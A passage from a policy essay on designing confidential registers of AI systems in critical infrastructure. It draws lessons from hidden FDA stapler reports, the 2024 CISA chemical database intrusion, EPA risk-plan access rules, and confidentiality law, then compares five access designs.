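After the article appeared, the FDA began a review of stapler safety. Lupkin (2019) reported that the agency had released 5.7 million previously hidden incidents. According to *56K surgical stapler malfunctions were hidden from public* in Becker's Hospital Review, the agency found more than 110,000 stapler malfunctions or injuries between 2011 and 2018, over half of them hidden. In 2021 the FDA reclassified the devices to supervise them more closely.

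The FDA had the hidden reports all along, so it could have acted earlier. In 2004, one of its officials had published an article about stapler failures. The timing of the review suggests that publicity changed the agency's priorities, although the FDA maintained that the programme had let it review reports more efficiently without losing quality.

Surgeons could have learned most of what they needed from the number of reports on each type of device, which would not have exposed any patient or trade secret. An overseer of AI systems could similarly publish how many entries and fault reports it has for each product, and how many entries are incomplete, without naming the utilities.

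### What the 2024 intrusion exposed

CISA ran the chemical security database, called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. On 19 January 2024 it ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products. CISA says it quickly followed its own order, but between 23 and 26 January an intruder got into the Ivanti device that protected the database. The intruder installed a hidden program for running commands and returned to it several times over two days.

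CISA (2024) told chemical companies in a letter that the intruder might have reached their descriptions of their chemicals, storage and site layout, their assessments of their own weaknesses, and their explanations of their security measures. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* adds that the documents covered alarms, barriers and cybersecurity controls. The database also held personal details of 506,191 people, which companies had submitted for checks against a terrorist watchlist.

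In this letter, dated 20 June, CISA told the companies that its investigation had ended without finding stolen data or any intrusion beyond the Ivanti device. But in an April notice to Congress, marked for official use only, CISA had said that it could not rule out theft with high confidence, because it had limited visibility into the "antiquated" system. Copies of the encryption keys were in the same system as the data, although CISA believed that the intruder could not have seen them. Grassley (2025), a US senator, attached the notice to a public letter the following March.

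The investigation was still under way in April, so CISA may have had better evidence by June. But a company deciding whether to change its locks and alarms would have wanted to know how certain CISA was. Secrecy also kept the public from learning that the agency that advises others on security had such poor visibility into its own database.

A security researcher and one of CISA's vendors helped discover the intrusion by alerting the agency. They also told it about a break-in at a second system, CISA Gateway.

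The chemical security programme had lost its legal authority six months earlier, so CISA was storing sensitive files for rules it could no longer enforce. According to the notice, much of the site information might be publicly available, but the personal data generally was not. An AI register would not need anything like the watchlist data. A duty officer's job title, phone number and email address would be enough.

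CISA also had trouble warning the people affected because the law had not allowed it to collect their addresses, so it asked companies to notify them voluntarily. An AI register with an emergency contact for each operator would at least let an overseer warn every operator whose entry a thief might have read.

If hackers copied a short central register of AI systems, they would learn which utility uses which product and model. That would be serious, but they would not get network drawings, security plans or detailed bills of materials if operators kept those themselves. It is harder to decide where to keep the fallback and control fields, because overseers need them quickly and they would probably be the most valuable part of the register to an attacker.

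### Public access to chemical risk plans

Americans have argued since the 1990s about who may read the risk management plans that chemical sites file with the EPA. EPA's *Accessing RMP Data* explains that the plans are public by law. They include a worst-case scenario, which estimates how far a chemical could spread and how many people live in the affected area.

In 1999 Congress ordered the government to weigh the safety benefits of public access to risk management plans against the risk that terrorists would use scenarios posted online. FMLink's *EPA and DOJ Propose Regulations For Public Access to Risk Management Plans* summarises the resulting compromise, in which the public could see everything but the government would keep the riskiest details off the internet. About 15,000 sites had filed plans by April 2000 (Federal Register, 2000).

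Officials decided field by field which worst-case data to make public. The regulation, as reproduced at CustomsMobile, allows the EPA to post the chemical's concentration and physical state and the statistical model behind the estimate, among other items. Anyone who wants the full scenario, including the number of people at risk, has to visit a federal reading room.

The Department of Justice's *Chemical Hazard Information* describes the federal reading rooms as offering read-only access to paper copies. EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)* says visitors may take notes but not make copies, and may see the scenarios for up to ten sites a month. At that rate, one person would need 96 years to read the scenarios for all 11,510 sites. The limit lets residents look up a nearby plant while making a national list very hard to compile, but the rooms would not help anyone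 during a fire.

Other parts of the plans are easier to get. People can request them from the federal government under the Freedom of Information Act. Coming Clean, an environmental health group, also points to copies at RMPmap.org and the Data Liberation Project.

Under later governments, the EPA expanded public access in 2017, removed some of the new duties in 2019, and expanded access again in 2024. According to a summary by the consultancy Primatech, at one of the more open stages the agency thought that reading rooms and local planning committees were not realistic sources of information for most people, and that residents with several sites nearby needed to compare them in one place. Its doubts about the committees were reasonable, since in a 2023 survey states reported 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status.

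The 2024 rule gave companies 45 days to answer requests from the public. The EPA also ran an online tool that mapped nearly 12,000 sites. It took the tool down in April 2025, after the American Chemistry Council and other industry groups had asked it to on security grounds, according to Environmental Health News' *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*.

The February 2026 proposal would end companies' duty to answer such requests and make the EPA's tool the only official channel. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a law firm's summary, notes that users could search by county or site name but would no longer have a map. When the EPA last updated *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, on 22 July 2026, the tool was still offline and the proposal was not yet final. People could still use reading rooms, request records, or enter an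 address to check whether a chemical accident could affect it.

The EPA's evidence for the change is thin. The agency relied on a 2000 Justice Department assessment and acknowledged in its proposal that it knew of no new data linking disclosure to crime. It also estimated that the information requirements cost about $12.8 million a year, which Chernila and Pacenza calculate as $1,112 per site.

Removing the tool probably did little to stop a determined attacker, who could use one of the older copies. It did more to hinder residents who wanted a quick answer. Chernila and Pacenza give the example of an explosion at the Valero refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, in March 2026, when the site's plan was no longer online. Their example is weak evidence of harm, because emergency crews can get plans from state or local officials or from the company, and having such data did not save the crew in West.

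Seven months after the explosion in West, Texas, the state fire marshal's office published an online map of the approximate locations of sites storing ammonium nitrate. It removed the map after the state attorney general's office ruled that the locations were confidential. However, the state chemist, another Texas agency, publishes the full addresses of businesses allowed to sell fertiliser, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom. The newsroom also found that Illinois, Iowa and Nebraska put their chemical data online, while Kentucky and Tennessee refused to provide a list of sites.

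Texas also refused to identify a building in Hopkins County where an inspector had found 45 tons of ammonium nitrate. The building was decaying and had no fire alarm or sprinklers, and workers used welding tools in the next room. The refusal kept neighbours from finding out about the danger or asking what the state had done about it. But the state chemist's list could have helped someone plan a theft.

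Public bodies that hold information about AI systems would need to agree on which fields to keep confidential. If a regulator withholds the name of a utility's AI vendor but a city council publishes the contract, the name is hidden only from people who don't look for the contract.

### What the law already protects

The EU's AI Act puts AI systems for policing, migration and border control in a non-public section of the EU database. Public bodies that use these systems also register there, and their entries omit the summaries of their fundamental rights and data protection assessments, according to the text published by the European Commission. An energy regulator that wanted to know whether a police tool had the same fault as a grid operator's assistant would have to ask one of the few authorities with access.

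The other tool is Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule. Authorities must protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests in the information they receive. They may request only what is strictly necessary, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it for its original purpose. The article also preserves their power to exchange information and issue warnings, so an overseer could still warn utilities about a faulty product.

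The duty to delete could conflict with using a register to investigate incidents. Investigators may need to know who was using a version that its developer withdrew a year earlier, but an official might think that an expired entry had served its purpose and delete it. A national law on infrastructure registers could avoid this by stating that entries are also kept for investigating past incidents, and by setting a retention limit of, for example, five years. Because Article 49(5) leaves these registers to member states, each country would have to write its own rule.

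US law protects infrastructure information in several ways. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The chemical security programme had its own category, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, which only authorised people could read. The broadest protection is the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which covers information about the security of infrastructure that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security. The public can't obtain this information under federal or state disclosure laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit against the company without its consent. The government may still use it to issue warnings if it protects the source.

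The 2002 law does not cover information that an agency compels a company to provide. It would therefore suit a voluntary federal register but not New York's order, under which utilities must report to a state regulator. A compulsory federal register would need its own confidentiality rule. Otherwise each request from the public could lead to a dispute about whether a vendor's choice of base model is a trade secret.

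### Five ways to arrange access

The table compares five designs for an AI register. The times are estimates and assume that entries are complete and current.

| Design | Which system failed? | What depends on it? | Who else is exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered access: overseers see every entry, others see part | Minutes | Minutes | Minutes |
| Public identifiers, restricted sites | Minutes, for anyone | Minutes for overseers; the public sees only links between products, models and hosts | Minutes for overseers; operators can check their own products |
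| Queries to operators or suppliers | Hours to days | Hours to days | Hours to days, with gaps |
| Published totals only | No answer | Only how common a model is | Only how many operators |
| Access in return for complete data | Minutes, for countries that qualify | Minutes, for countries that qualify | Minutes, but only in countries that qualify |

Layered access is the fastest design for an overseer, but one break-in could expose the whole register. It also helps only the overseers on the access list. The history of the ammonium nitrate lists suggests that agencies won't always share data unprompted. Lawmakers could therefore name the authorities that may read the register and let them open entries from other sectors during an incident. If the register logged every search, a supervisor could check afterwards that each one was justified.

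A register could publish product identifiers while restricting information about where the products are used, much as the FDA publishes a catalogue of medical devices while hospitals keep their patients' records. The public catalogue would list each AI product's code, versions, base model and host, and a restricted part would record which utilities use it.

Suppose an overseer announces that one version of a base model is faulty. Any utility could look up its own tools in the public catalogue and act without waiting for the overseer to call. Even utilities that had failed to register could do this, which a restricted list would not allow. But competitors would see which model each vendor used, as they already can with generative AI apps in China. An attacker would also learn which products shared a weakness, though not where they were installed.

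Querying operators during an incident, rather than keeping a register, would leave no central list to steal, but answers would arrive later and some might be missing. If 24 operators each have an 80% chance of replying within a day, the overseer can expect about 19 replies that day and has only a 0.5% chance of hearing from all 24. If it instead asks their three vendors, and each has a 90% chance of replying, the chance that all three reply is 73%.

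A vendor could also warn its customers itself and tell the overseer only how many it had warned. This would keep its customer list confidential, but the overseer could not tell whether the customers included a hospital's water supplier or check that the warnings had arrived. The vendor of an open-weight model may not have a customer list.

Published totals reveal the least, but they would have corrected surgeons' mistaken view of staplers. In the hypothetical case, the overseer could learn from them how common the suspect model was, but not whom to call.

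Small totals can identify companies. If a region has only two water companies and the published figure is two, readers can tell that both use the product. Statisticians often withhold counts below a threshold such as five, but readers can sometimes work out the missing number by subtraction. If the published figures show that 20 water companies use a product and 19 of them are large, the remaining user must be small, and local people may be able to guess which company it is.

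ICDE, the nuclear industry's exchange of records on shared failures, gives members access in return for complete data. According to Chatri and colleagues, a country that submits its full experience with diesel generators from 1990 to 2010 gets all the other members' data on diesel generators for those years, however many reactors or failures it has. A country that leaves out embarrassing events no longer meets the condition. Outsiders can't use the database, but the members publish summary reports.

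EU countries could adopt the same rule for their national registers of AI in infrastructure. A country that had registered every high-risk system in its water sector could search the other participants' water entries. That would give governments a reason to fill in their registers and let an overseer trace a product sold in 12 countries. Someone would have to check that each country's entries were complete, perhaps by comparing them with vendors' customer lists.

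The rule would be harmful in an emergency if countries applied it strictly, because those with the weakest registers would see nothing, and their utilities might be the least able to discover a fault on their own. ICDE can exclude these countries without much harm because it mainly supports research that takes years to publish. In an AI register, the rule could cover only routine searches, and every participant could have a separate duty to warn any country where a faulty product may be in use.
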